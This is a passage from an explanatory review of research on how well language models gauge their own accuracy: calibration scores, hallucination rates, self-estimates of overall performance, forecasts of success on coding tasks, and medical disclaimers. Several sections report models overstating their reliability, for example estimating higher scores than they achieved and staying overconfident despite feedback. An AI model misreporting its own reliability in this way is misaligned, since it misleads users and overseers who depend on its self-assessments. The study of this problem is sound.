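| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 | 0.169 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | 0.344 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have the same Brier score after rounding. Claude ranks first on the unrounded scores, but by less than the scores varied from run to run. Gemini got 7 percentage points more of the answers right, which gives it an advantage on the Brier score, so Claude's confidence figures had to be more useful for the two to tie. Compared with giving the same confidence for every answer, Claude's figures improved its score by 0.079 and Gemini's by 0.040. The volunteer gained the most, 0.103, despite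 being less accurate than either model. Gemini 2.5 Pro would have scored equally well by giving the same figure every time.

Which model is best calibrated depends on the measure. ffrench-Constant and colleagues name Claude Opus 4.6 the best calibrated, based on its Brier score. By ECE, GPT-5 at standard effort is very slightly better calibrated, and the volunteer is better calibrated than both.

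Claude Opus 4.6 was also underconfident on all four kinds of question. Newer models are not always better. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was among the most recent Google models tested, but it had the worst score by a wide margin. Nearly all its confidence figures were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%. GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at standard, but was slightly worse at high effort, at 0.121. These results come from 200 unusual questions, so the ranking may not hold for everyday ones.

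### Whether confidence identifies the wrong answers

In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) investigate whether a model's confidence reflects what that particular model can do, or only how hard a question looks to models in general. They asked 20 models to judge, yes or no, whether they could answer each question in six benchmarks covering facts, law, mathematics and scientific code.

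They then used factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few hidden scales behind many related answers. Their version treats each "yes" as a hidden signal passing a threshold that differs between models. Two models can then count as similar if they find the same questions hard, even if one says "yes" much more readily. On one set of general-knowledge questions, a single scale accounted for about 55% of the variation in confidence. The models mostly agreed on which questions looked hard and differed in where they set the threshold. (The method's assumptions failed for mathematics and code, so Moran and Whiting treat those results as exploratory.)

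The shared impression of difficulty predicted real difficulty only moderately well. Its correlation with the models' performance on the general-knowledge questions was 0.59, but fell to 0.23 when Moran and Whiting excluded questions that nearly all the models got right, nearly all got wrong, or nearly all gave the same confidence judgement on.

They also compared the models in pairs. If one model says it can answer a question and another says it can't, the first should do better. But the relationship between what the models said and how they did was close to zero (0.037 on the general-knowledge questions, where 1 is perfect agreement), and it disappeared between models of similar overall accuracy. Mathematics seemed to be an exception, but the reasoning models had often started solving the problem when asked only whether they could.

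When GPT-4o was asked repeatedly about the same general-knowledge questions, it said "yes" more often for those it could answer, with an AUROC of 0.73. But the average judgement of all the models predicted GPT-4o's success slightly better, at 0.75. The difference was larger for Claude 3 Haiku, at 0.62 for its own judgements and 0.75 for the average. A signal that reflects general difficulty can still help someone using a single chatbot, but it is much less useful for choosing between chatbots or for finding a gap in one model's knowledge that the others don't share. The models gave their yes or no before answering, so the study doesn't directly test percentages stated after an answer.

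*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) is a narrower study that did use percentages, and some of its models are more recent. Six models read three short handwritten exam answers about happiness, written by a boy of 17, a woman of 28 and a man of 45. The models had to match each answer to its writer and give their confidence in each match from 0 to 100. The boy's answer was formal and cautious, and the 45-year-old's was a joke about hockey tickets, so style was a misleading clue to age. Random matching would get a third right on average.

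The first three columns of figures in the table come from prompts with no information about the texts' source. The correlations also cover prompts that described the source or reminded the model that people adapt their writing to their readers.

| Model | Mean confidence | Share right | Overconfidence | Correlation of confidence with being right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 67% | 94% | −27 points | +0.12 |
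| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87% | 76% | +10 points | −0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64% | 63% | +1 point | −0.02 |
| Grok 4.5 | 73% | 35% | +38 points | −0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 25% | +60 points | −0.27 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 88% | 23% | +65 points | +0.02 |

Each model had a typical level of confidence and stayed close to it. DeepSeek V4's stated confidence varied by only about five points around its average, whether it was right or wrong. A confidence of 88% was therefore better evidence that the answer came from DeepSeek or Gemini than that it was correct. Three of the models were more confident when they were wrong than when they were right. GPT-5.6 Sol was barely overconfident on average, but its stated confidence did not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

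Lee used only three texts, chosen because they defy stereotypes, so these percentages are not typical error rates. With so few texts, the correlations also depend largely on which ones happened to mislead a model. Lee presents the work as a case study, and it is good evidence both that severe overconfidence was still possible in 2026 and that not every model has the problem. Overconfidence fell from 60 points in OpenAI's GPT-4o to 1 point in its GPT-5.6 Sol, released about two years later. The newer model also declined to match the texts in 15 sessions, which GPT-4o never did.

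### Answering without knowing

Declining to answer is another way to express doubt, and the leading models of late 2026 differ greatly in how often they do it. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures this with a benchmark of factual questions from fields such as law, health and software. Its "hallucination rate", as the firm defines it in *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, is

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{not attempted}}$$

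The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions a model failed to answer correctly. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives November rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum reasoning effort. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives late October rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

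A model can have a hallucination rate of 59% and still get far fewer than 59% of questions wrong. Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort gets 79% of the questions right, the highest accuracy in the test. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, is 67. That implies it gets about 12% wrong and leaves about 9% unanswered or only partly answered, so its hallucination rate is about 57% (12 out of 21). A model that answers few questions correctly can also have a low rate if it often declines to answer. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest rates, at 8%.

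"Hallucination rate" can refer to quite different measurements. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reported that OpenAI's own rate for GPT-6 Astra was first 4.2% and later 2%, while Artificial Analysis had measured 51%. Comparisons over time are also difficult, because Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy and added new ones in October.

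The benchmark measures willingness to answer. It doesn't collect confidence ratings, so a wrong answer counts the same whether the model would have given it a 30% or a 99% chance of being right. The decision to answer also depends on the penalty for a mistake. The net score adds one point for a right answer and subtracts one for a wrong answer, so a model trying to maximise it should answer whenever its chance of being right is above 50%. Even a perfectly calibrated model would give many wrong answers under that policy. A model that answers only when it is 95% sure can have a low hallucination rate, but it is still overconfident if only 80% of those answers are right.

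## Overall self-estimates compared with confidence in each answer

When a model's estimate of its overall accuracy is lower than its average confidence in individual answers, the answers have to be graded to find out which figure is wrong. Few experiments measure the estimate, the average confidence and the actual accuracy on the same questions.

### Splitting overconfidence in two

The full measurement has four steps:

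1. Before the test, the researcher describes the questions and asks the model how many it will get right.
2. The model answers the questions one at a time and, after each answer, states the probability that it is correct.
3. After the last question, the researcher asks how many answers were right, without having revealed any results.
4. The researcher marks the answers.

Let *c̄* be the mean item-level confidence, *m* the overall estimate and *a* the share right. Either overall estimate can serve as *m*, as long as the researcher says which one it is. Subtracting *m* and adding it back splits overconfidence into two parts:

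$$\underbrace{\bar c - a}_{\text{item-level overconfidence}} = \underbrace{(\bar c - m)}_{\text{overall-item gap}} + \underbrace{(m - a)}_{\text{error of the overall estimate}}$$

For example, a model might answer 20 questions with a mean confidence of 90%, estimate that 15 of its answers are correct (75%), and get 13 right (65%). Its mean confidence is then 25 percentage points too high. The overall-item gap, the difference between its mean confidence and its overall estimate, accounts for 15 of those points. The other 10 are the amount by which the overall estimate is also too high.

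The same 25 points can divide in very different ways:

| Overall estimate | Overall-item gap | Error of the overall estimate | What the model got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 20 | +40 points | −15 points | Too confident about the answers, too modest about the set |
| 13 of 20 | +25 points | 0 | Too confident about the answers only |
| 15 of 20 | +15 points | +10 points | Too confident about both, less so about the set |
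| 18 of 20 | 0 | +25 points | Equally overconfident about both |

Only the first three rows show a model that is humble about its answers as a whole but overconfident in individual ones. In the last row, the model's overall estimate matches its confidence in each answer, but both are far from its actual accuracy.

The gap between a model's overall estimate and its average confidence in individual answers doesn't depend on how the answers are marked. This is useful because answer keys contain mistakes, and *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) found that incomplete or disputed reference answers materially distort calibration estimates. If the key wrongly rejects one of the 20 answers, the measured overconfidence in individual answers and the measured error of the overall estimate both rise by 5 points, but the gap stays the same.

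### Controls

The forecast and the answers should come from separate sessions, so that the forecast can't influence the answers. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, did this for coding tasks. They asked the model in one prompt how likely it was to solve a problem, and in a separate prompt to solve it. They also turned off the models' hidden reasoning, because a model that can reason before forecasting may solve the problem first. Describing the questions without showing them also prevents this, but the model may then imagine harder or easier questions than the real ones.

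When a model estimates its total score after answering, it can add up its twenty confidence percentages if they are still in the conversation. A mean confidence of 90% then gives an estimate of 18 correct answers, so a gap of zero between the estimate and the mean confidence is evidence only that the model added correctly.

Recent models are good at this kind of tallying. In *LADDER*, Yin, Liang and colleagues (2026) gave three models a record of 398 answers marked right or wrong and asked for their accuracy in each subject. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro were off by about one percentage point or less on average, and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B was off by 16.5 points. A researcher can therefore ask for the estimate twice, once in the original conversation and once in a fresh session that shows the questions and answers without the model's earlier percentages. The difference between the two estimates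 shows how much the model relied on those percentages.

Question order should vary between runs, because a few hard questions at the end could lower the estimate that follows. The order of the requests matters too. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to rate several qualities after each answer, including effort, ability and confidence. They shuffled the other ratings but always asked for confidence last, so that it couldn't influence the rest.

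The evidence on whether wording affects confidence ratings is mixed. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* warns that confidence can shift with small changes in how a prompt asks for it. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that their ratings held up when they replaced the numerical scale with words or asked for one rating at a time. But effort ratings gave less over-optimistic predictions of success than confidence ratings did. A careful experiment would use several wordings for both the question about each answer and the question about overall performance.

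### Chatbots and people on the same tasks

In five studies between November 2023 and March 2025, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) gave people and chatbots the same tasks and asked for their confidence in each answer and an estimate of their total score. The main text of *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* reports the totals and the AUROC of the item-level confidence, but not its average. It therefore shows the error in the overall estimates, but not how far they differed from the average confidence in individual answers.

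The first two studies were about predicting events. Each week for ten weeks, people and chatbots predicted the results of American football games and then estimated how many of their predictions would come true. ChatGPT-3.5 got 66.4% right and estimated 67.1%. Google's Bard, the predecessor of Gemini, got 56.7% right and estimated 65.7%. People got 60.6% right and estimated 58.7%. Each chatbot made only one set of predictions a week, so the chatbots' averages are rough.

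The second study took place on 9 March 2024, the day before the Oscars, and covered nine awards. Over 15 runs, ChatGPT-3.5 averaged 5.20 correct predictions and estimated 5.83. Gemini 1.0 Ultra averaged 6.13 and estimated 6.13. People averaged 3.65 and estimated 4.29. Although Gemini's average estimate matched its average score, its confidence in each prediction did little to distinguish correct predictions from incorrect ones. Its item-level AUROC was 0.58, only slightly above the 0.5 expected by chance, while ChatGPT's was 0.75.

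The other three studies also asked for a forecast, after a short practice round with feedback:

- In the sketch task, participants had to say what 20 hand-drawn pictures showed. Cash and colleagues ran ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash 30 times each in May and June 2024.
- The trivia task had 22 questions about popular culture, each asking whether a number was higher or lower than a given value. Two Claude models (Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 3.5), Gemini 1.5 Flash and ChatGPT-4o did it 100 times each in January and February 2025.
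- The university task had 30 higher-or-lower questions about an unnamed American university, such as which sports team had better grades. The answers were not online. ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Haiku 3.5 did it 100 times each in March 2025.

The table gives average numbers of answers. The error column is calculated from them.

| Task | Participant | Forecast | Right | Estimate afterwards | Error afterwards | AUROC of item confidence |
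|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches (20) | ChatGPT | 13.23 | 12.50 | 16.07 | +18 points | 0.76 |
| | Gemini | 10.03 | 0.93 | 14.40 | +67 points | 0.74 |
| | People | 13.10 | 12.38 | 12.87 | +2 points | 0.79 |
| Trivia (22) | ChatGPT | 17.14 | 13.81 | 17.21 | +15 points | 0.57 |
| | Gemini | 14.76 | 9.82 | 16.47 | +30 points | 0.62 |
| | Claude Sonnet | 14.11 | 16.16 | 15.06 | −5 points | 0.65 |
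| | Claude Haiku | 14.76 | 13.16 | 13.69 | +2 points | 0.48 |
| | People | 11.15 | 11.52 | 9.69 | −8 points | 0.50 |
| University (30) | ChatGPT | 22.69 | 16.30 | 22.92 | +22 points | 0.54 |
| | Gemini | 17.75 | 16.68 | 20.24 | +12 points | 0.58 |
| | Claude Sonnet | 18.94 | 19.28 | 20.26 | +3 points | 0.52 |
| | Claude Haiku | 18.04 | 14.10 | 17.48 | +11 points | 0.54 |
| | People | 17.96 | 15.45 | 16.72 | +4 points | 0.52 |

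In nine of the ten chatbot rows, the estimate made afterwards was higher than the actual score. A chatbot like this may come with a warning that it makes mistakes, but it still overestimates its total score, so the humility is only in the wording.

Gemini's sketch results are the extreme case. It recognised fewer than one sketch in 20, so it had probably seen almost nothing but errors in the practice round, yet it still predicted that it would recognise ten. After the main round, it estimated that it had recognised more than 14. Its confidence in individual answers had an AUROC of 0.74, but this figure is unreliable because so few answers were right. Claude Haiku showed the opposite pattern on trivia. Its overall estimate was within one answer of its score, but its confidence in individual answers didn't help identify the wrong ones.

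ChatGPT's forecast for the sketches was close to its score, but its estimate rose by almost three sketches after it did the task. Cash and colleagues suggest that people can draw on the experience of struggling with a question, and that chatbots lack such cues. Or ChatGPT may have added up its confidence figures, which would give 16 out of 20 if they averaged about 80%.

Both people and some of the models estimated their scores more accurately after some tasks, although Bittel, in *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, a Carnegie Mellon University news article about the study, reports that only the people seemed able to adjust their expectations afterwards. People's average error in estimating their sketch scores fell from 2.95 sketches to 2.36. Their improvement on the university questions was only marginally significant, and they did not improve on trivia. Claude Haiku improved on both tasks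 it took, Claude Sonnet improved on one of its two, and Gemini got worse every time.

On trivia, people estimated on average that they had got 44% right, which is lower than the score expected from guessing. Their confidence scale started at 50%, so their mean confidence in each answer must have been at least 6 points higher than their overall estimate. This fits the older experiments in which people gave too little credit to lucky guesses. None of the chatbots' average estimates fell below the bottom of the scale, so the size of their gaps can't be inferred in the same way.

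The comparison has limits. Cash and colleagues acknowledge that a hundred runs of one chatbot are much more alike than a hundred people, so the chatbots' averages look more certain than they are. People could also earn small bonuses for accurate estimates. All the models are now old, and the newest, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, date from early 2025.

### Bounding the gap in newer models

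Yin and colleagues tested 18 models, most of them newer, on 500 multiple-choice questions from 20 subjects in MMLU, a widely used exam-style benchmark. The models gave a percentage confidence with each answer. In a separate request, they estimated their accuracy in each subject without any record of their answers, so they couldn't calculate these estimates by adding up the confidences they had given.

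The study doesn't report mean confidence, but it does report ECE, which limits how far mean confidence can be from accuracy. Since opposite errors in different bins can't cancel out in ECE, average overconfidence must lie between −ECE and +ECE. Write *e* for the error of the overall estimate. Rearranging the split gives

$$-\text{ECE} - e \;\le\; \text{overall-item gap} \;\le\; \text{ECE} - e$$

For GPT-5.4, *e* is +0.8 points and ECE is 13.2, so the gap lies between −14.0 and +12.4 points. The table gives the same calculation for five models, in percentage points except for the share right. The ranges are approximate because the error of the overall estimate weights subjects equally, while ECE weights answers equally.

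| Model | Share right | Error of the overall estimate | ECE | Overall-item gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.6% | +25.1 | 25.9 | −51.0 to +0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.8% | +0.8 | 13.2 | −14.0 to +12.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.8% | −5.9 | 3.2 | +2.7 to +9.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.4% | −22.5 | 2.2 | +20.3 to +24.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 92.8% | −68.2 | 4.7 | +63.5 to +72.9 |

GPT-5.4 is the best candidate for the pattern. Its overall estimate was almost exactly right, but it gave more than 70% confidence to about nine in ten of its wrong answers. Most of its ECE is therefore probably overconfidence, which would put its gap at about 12 points, near the top of the range. Qwen2.5-7B gave high confidence to even more of its wrong answers, but its gap is probably close to zero because it was about 25 points too confident about both its individual answers and its overall score.

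Claude Opus 4.7 has a large gap for a different reason. Its confidence in single answers was about right on average, and its overall estimate was far too low. This is humility without specific overconfidence. Eight of the 18 models have a range entirely above zero, and all eight got at least 90% right and had an ECE below 7 points. In these models, most or all of the gap comes from underestimating the set, so a large gap alone doesn't show that a model is too sure of its claims. (Yin and colleagues could score only 1,167 of Claude Opus 4.7's 2,500 attempts, so its figures are less secure.)

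Overall estimates are also unstable. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's estimate implied an accuracy of about 25% on MMLU, where it scored 93%. On ten categories of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the benchmark, its average estimate and its score were both 86%. An estimate that changes this much between two similar tests is poor evidence of humility.

GPT-5.4's accurate estimate on MMLU may have been partly luck, because it estimated about 84% on both tests but scored 83% on MMLU and 60% on MMLU-Pro. Across the eight models that took MMLU-Pro, average estimates ranged from 74% to 87%, while scores ranged from 51% to 88%. The scores are imprecise, with 150 questions per model, but they clearly varied much more than the estimates. The lowest-scoring models overestimated themselves and most of the highest-scoring ones underestimated themselves, much as confidence in single answers is too high on hard questions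 and too low on easy ones.

The subject estimates did little to identify weak subjects either. Yin and colleagues measured how well each model's estimates matched the differences in its performance between subjects, setting aside any general over- or underestimate. For 12 of the 18 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, using the same estimate for every subject would have matched those differences better.

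### Forecasting success on coding tasks

Chatbots increasingly do work that takes many steps, where a good forecast can prevent a failed attempt. Barkan and colleagues tested such forecasts in three experiments, using models up to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from late 2025. Their "predicted success rate" averages a model's forecasts for single tasks. It is an item-level figure given in advance, because nobody asked the models how many tasks they would solve in total.

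In the first experiment, the models forecast their success on 1,140 short programming problems. The prompt warned that a wrong forecast could lead to a very serious mistake, but every model was overconfident. Most did better than chance at distinguishing the problems they would solve from those they would not. More capable Claude models were less overconfident, but GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

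The second experiment gave the models feedback. Each model was offered nine programming contracts in a row, earning $1 for a correct solution and losing $1 for a wrong one. Barkan and colleagues chose problems that gave the model a 50% chance of success, let it see all its earlier results, and repeated the sequence 512 times. They also told the models in the instructions that failing an accepted contract was a sign of overconfidence. After eight contracts, every model's average forecast of its chance of success was still above 50%.

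The models differed more in their behavior. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and roughly broke even. Sonnet's stated confidence fell much less than its acceptance rate, so it became more cautious without becoming much better at predicting its success. In general, the models' decisions were close to rational given their forecasts, but the forecasts were too high.

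One possible remedy for this pattern is to show models their past failures, which should make their overall estimates modest. The models had this record when they made each forecast. It lowered some forecasts, but those still exceeded the models' actual success rates.

The third experiment used 499 software repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Each model could use tools, for example to run commands, up to 70 times per task. It estimated its chance of success after each use and again after submitting its solution. All ten models were overconfident. Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident as it worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. Models that could reason at length did no better than the others.

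For the Sonnet models, AUROC rose early in a task and later fell below its starting level. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would solve and more slowly on tasks they would fail, so the gap between the two groups first widened and then narrowed. Several Sonnet models improved their AUROC again when asked to reflect on the finished solution. As with ChatGPT and the sketches, doing the work tended to raise a model's estimate whether or not the work was good. The models gave their estimates within one continuing task, so earlier estimates may have influenced later ones.

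### Averaging confidence over a task

An average of a model's confidence in each answer can look like an overall self-estimate. Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026), in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, used such an average to compare the two levels, as a side question in a study of how models forget skills during further training. They tested three small Qwen models on seven multiple-choice tasks. For each question, they calculated a confidence from the probability the model assigned to each answer option. They then averaged these confidences over each task to estimate the model's competence at it.

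The study did not collect an overall estimate from the model. Since *m* equals *c̄*, the overall-item gap is zero by construction, and the study can't show whether a model is humbler about a set of answers than about the individual answers. It does show whether good item-level confidence produces a good estimate for the whole task. All errors below are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Item-level AUROC | Item-level ECE | Error of task estimate | Rank correlation across tasks | Error using four marked answers |
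|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.681 | 0.331 | 0.328 | 0.679 | 0.176 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.756 | 0.238 | 0.235 | 0.607 | 0.163 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.787 | 0.069 | 0.059 | 0.857 | 0.137 |

The rank correlation is 1 if a model's average confidence puts the seven tasks in the same order as its accuracy. Qwen3-4B had better item-level confidence than Qwen3-1.7B but a slightly lower rank correlation. Cho and colleagues conclude that better calibration of single answers doesn't guarantee a better ranking of tasks. The evidence is weak, because with only seven tasks, one or two tasks changing places could account for the difference.

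For each model, the error of the task estimate is nearly as large as the item-level ECE, so averaging over many questions removed little of the error. Averaging would have removed more if the model had been overconfident about some answers and underconfident about others in the same task.

For the two Qwen3 models, marking four answers gave a better estimate of accuracy than averaging the models' confidence in all their answers. Qwen3.5-4B was much better calibrated, and even marking 16 answers gave a slightly larger error (0.071) than averaging its confidence. When a model is poorly calibrated, a user can learn more about its reliability on some kind of question by checking a few answers than by collecting confidence percentages.

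### Why a disclaimer does not fit the formula

The split needs a number for *m*, the overall estimate, but "I can make mistakes" implies only that *m* is below 100%. If mean confidence is 90%, the gap (mean confidence minus *m*) could be anything from about −10 points, if *m* is just below 100%, to +90 points, if *m* is zero.

A researcher could ask the model what error rate its warning implies. The reply would be a usable overall estimate, but the researcher could have asked for one without the warning, and the model might give the same number to a user who never saw it. The researcher could also ask readers how many errors they expect after seeing the warning. Their answers would measure how they understand the warning, which may differ from what the model would estimate.

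The choice of translation can change the sign of the gap. In the example with 20 answers, one reader might take the disclaimer to mean that one answer in 20 is wrong. This makes *m* 95% and the gap −5 points, so the disclaimer implies fewer errors than the item-level confidence does. Another reader might take it to mean that one in four is wrong, which makes *m* 75% and the gap +15 points. The model's answers and percentages are the same in both cases. Its item-level overconfidence is also 25 points in both, because *m* cancels out of the sum.

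## What disclaimers and hedges in ordinary answers reveal

When a model isn't asked for a percentage, its answer may include a disclaimer, a hedge on a particular claim, or neither. Researchers can score disclaimers and hedges much as they score percentages, by comparing wrong answers with right ones.

A warning gives information about an answer only if it appears more often when the answer is wrong. Let *h* be the share of wrong answers that carry the warning and *f* the share of right answers that carry it. In a random pair of one wrong and one right answer, the chance that only the wrong one has the warning is *h*(1 − *f*). A tie, where both have it or neither does, counts as half as usual, which gives

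$$\text{AUROC} = h(1-f) + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[hf + (1-h)(1-f)\bigr] = \tfrac{1}{2} + \frac{h-f}{2}$$

If a model adds a disclaimer to every answer, the disclaimer appears on all wrong answers (*h* = 1) and all right ones (*f* = 1), so its AUROC is 0.5. A disclaimer that a model adds at random to 30% of answers also has an AUROC of 0.5. A warning on 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones has an AUROC of 0.7. Calculating AUROC requires both rates, but many studies report only one.

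### Disclaimers on health questions

Most research on generic disclaimers uses health questions. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Health-related Queries with Presuppositions*, Kaur, Choudhury and Pruthi (2023) built UPHILL, a set of 1,945 health claims, and tested several systems on it in October 2023. When asked neutral questions such as "Are vegetarians unaffected by COVID?", the four main systems agreed with between 23% and 32% of the false claims.

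The researchers then read 100 of these false answers from each system. A generic disclaimer telling the user to consult medical professionals appeared in 25% of ChatGPT's, 28% of GPT-4's and 32% of Bing Copilot's. InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model, rarely added one.

These figures give *h* but not *f*, the rate of disclaimers on correct answers. If GPT-4 also added the disclaimer to 28% of its correct answers, the disclaimer didn't help users tell which answers were false. If it added the disclaimer to 10% of them, the AUROC was 0.59.

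The answers qualified the claim itself more often than they gave generic disclaimers. In the same samples, 89% of ChatGPT's false answers, 76% of Copilot's and 64% of GPT-4's agreed with the claim only conditionally, often adding that the research was at an early stage. But most of these ChatGPT and GPT-4 answers were long and avoided a clear position. A model that writes this way about everything will also hedge true claims.

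About 9% of ChatGPT's answers to the whole question set began with a disclaimer such as "As an AI language model, I cannot provide". In 84% of those answers, ChatGPT still gave information about the claim.

In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) looked for a narrower kind of disclaimer, a statement that the model is not a medical professional or is not qualified to give medical advice. They collected 500 medical questions that people commonly type into search engines, 100 in each of five areas. In early 2025 they asked 17 models every question three times. The years in the table are the models' release years.

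| Release year | Models | Average share of answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 3 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 9 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 4 | 0.97% |

Two models strongly affect this trend. The 2022 figure is for GPT-3.5 Turbo alone. In 2024, Gemini 1.5 Flash had a rate of 57.2%, so the other eight models must have averaged only about 1%. Most models had therefore almost stopped adding these disclaimers a year earlier than the averages suggest. Sharma and colleagues estimate a steady fall of 8.1 percentage points a year, but they fitted a straight line to four yearly averages.

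The 2022 figure also depends heavily on one topic. GPT-3.5 Turbo added a disclaimer to 80.7% of its answers about mental health, 27.3% about symptoms and treatment, 13.7% about emergencies, 9.6% about test results and 0.3% about drug safety and interactions. Its average across the other four topics was 12.7%. Sharma and colleagues did not check these answers for accuracy, so they could not compare the disclaimers with errors. But GPT-3.5 Turbo probably did not make hundreds of times as many mistakes about mental health as about drug interactions.

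The format of the question also affects how often models add disclaimers, and the direction of the effect varies by model. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, a study of questions about low back pain, found health disclaimers in 82.8% of answers to text questions and 28% of answers to questions with images. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's rate was 100% for text questions and zero for questions with images. In Sharma and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.0 Flash added disclaimers to only 2.1% of its answers to text questions, but to between 26% and 69% of its answers about images, depending on the type of image.

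### Disclaimers, accuracy and clinical risk

Sharma and colleagues compared disclaimers with accuracy for models that interpret medical images. Models that made more accurate diagnoses added fewer disclaimers (correlation −0.64 across all images). The link was strongest for mammograms (−0.70) and was not statistically significant for chest X-rays or skin photographs.

This correlation compares whole models, so it doesn't show that any model adds disclaimers more often when it is wrong. Suppose model A reads 60% of images correctly and adds a disclaimer to 30% of its answers, right or wrong, while model B reads 80% correctly and never adds one. The less accurate model has more disclaimers, but within each model, disclaimers predict errors no better than chance (an AUROC of 0.5). If a researcher pools equal numbers of answers from both, 20% of the wrong answers and 13% of the right ones carry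 a disclaimer. The whole difference comes from which model wrote the answer, which a user of model A already knows.

Release date could also explain the correlation. Newer models tend to be more accurate and to include fewer disclaimers in their answers, and either change could have happened without the other.

The result for clinical risk is more informative, because it compares answers from the same models. The models added disclaimers more often to high-risk images, such as suspicious mammograms, X-rays showing pneumonia and malignant skin lesions. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, for example, added disclaimers to 34% of its answers on all mammograms and 52% of those on the most suspicious category. So something in the image affected whether a disclaimer appeared. But a model can read a high-risk image correctly, and a disclaimer on a correct diagnosis of cancer reflects the seriousness of the disease.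 The researchers would have had to compare disclaimers with errors image by image to show that the two were connected.

Knebel, Priglinger and Schworm (2025) came closer to a direct test in *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies*. They wrote ten short descriptions of eye problems in a patient's words and gave each one to both chatbots five times. They judged 50% of ChatGPT-4o's answers and 38% of DeepSeek R1's to be potentially harmful.

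For each of the ten cases, they compared the share of answers stating that the AI cannot give a diagnosis with the share that were potentially harmful. DeepSeek R1 showed almost no correlation between the two, though ten cases are too few to rule out a modest one. DeepSeek also added this disclaimer more often than ChatGPT-4o, although its answers were, if anything, less often harmful. Sharma and colleagues found the opposite pattern across image models, which is another reason not to treat a model's disclaimer rate as a guide to its accuracy.

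### Advice to see a doctor

Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer. Reis (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, did count it, and found it almost everywhere. The study used 227 real queries from people who had undiagnosed symptoms and had not yet seen anyone about them. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3 answered each query in July 2025, giving 908 responses. Each response received the highest level that applied:

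1. No disclaimer and no advice to see a professional.
2. A general disclaimer, such as "I am not a doctor".
3. Advice to see a doctor if the symptoms persist or get worse.
4. Advice to see a doctor.
5. Advice to see a doctor urgently.

About 97% of the responses were at level 3 or above. An answer ending "You should make an appointment with your GP" would count as level 4 here but as having no disclaimer in Sharma and colleagues' study. The two results are compatible because models had almost stopped saying they were not doctors but still told people to see one. Every query in the later study came from someone with an unexplained symptom, which also made such advice more likely.

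The scale can't show how common general disclaimers were, because it counts an answer with both "I am not a doctor" and a referral only as a referral. UPHILL used yet another definition, treating advice to consult professionals as a generic disclaimer. The three studies' percentages therefore don't form a meaningful trend over time.

The strength of the advice closely followed the urgency of the problem. A doctor and a psychologist had rated each query as low, intermediate or high urgency. Of the 160 responses to high-urgency queries, only 4 were below level 4. Of the 308 responses to low-urgency queries, only 15 told the person to seek care urgently. (GPT-4o assigned the levels, including those for its own answers, and its agreement with two doctors was moderate to substantial.)

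Reis did not assess whether the medical advice was accurate. Even if the study had, a referral would be an odd measure of doubt, because telling someone with sudden loss of vision to go to hospital is part of a correct answer. A model that was certain of its diagnosis should still give that advice.

Very common or very rare warnings can also carry only limited information. Suppose half of a model's answers are wrong. If 97% of all its answers include a warning, the warnings are most informative when every answer without one is right. Even then, *h* is 100%, *f* is 94%, and the AUROC is only 0.53. If 1% include a warning, the AUROC is at most 0.51, which requires all of those answers to be wrong. Users could therefore learn very little about errors from the mere presence of a referral in 2025, or of "I am not a doctor", regardless of what information the models had about their own errors.

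### Warnings on the page

Sharma and colleagues sent their questions through the companies' APIs, so they received the answers without any warnings that a chat page may display. GPT-4.5 added no disclaimers to its answers, but someone using it in ChatGPT would still have had the company's standing warning on the page.

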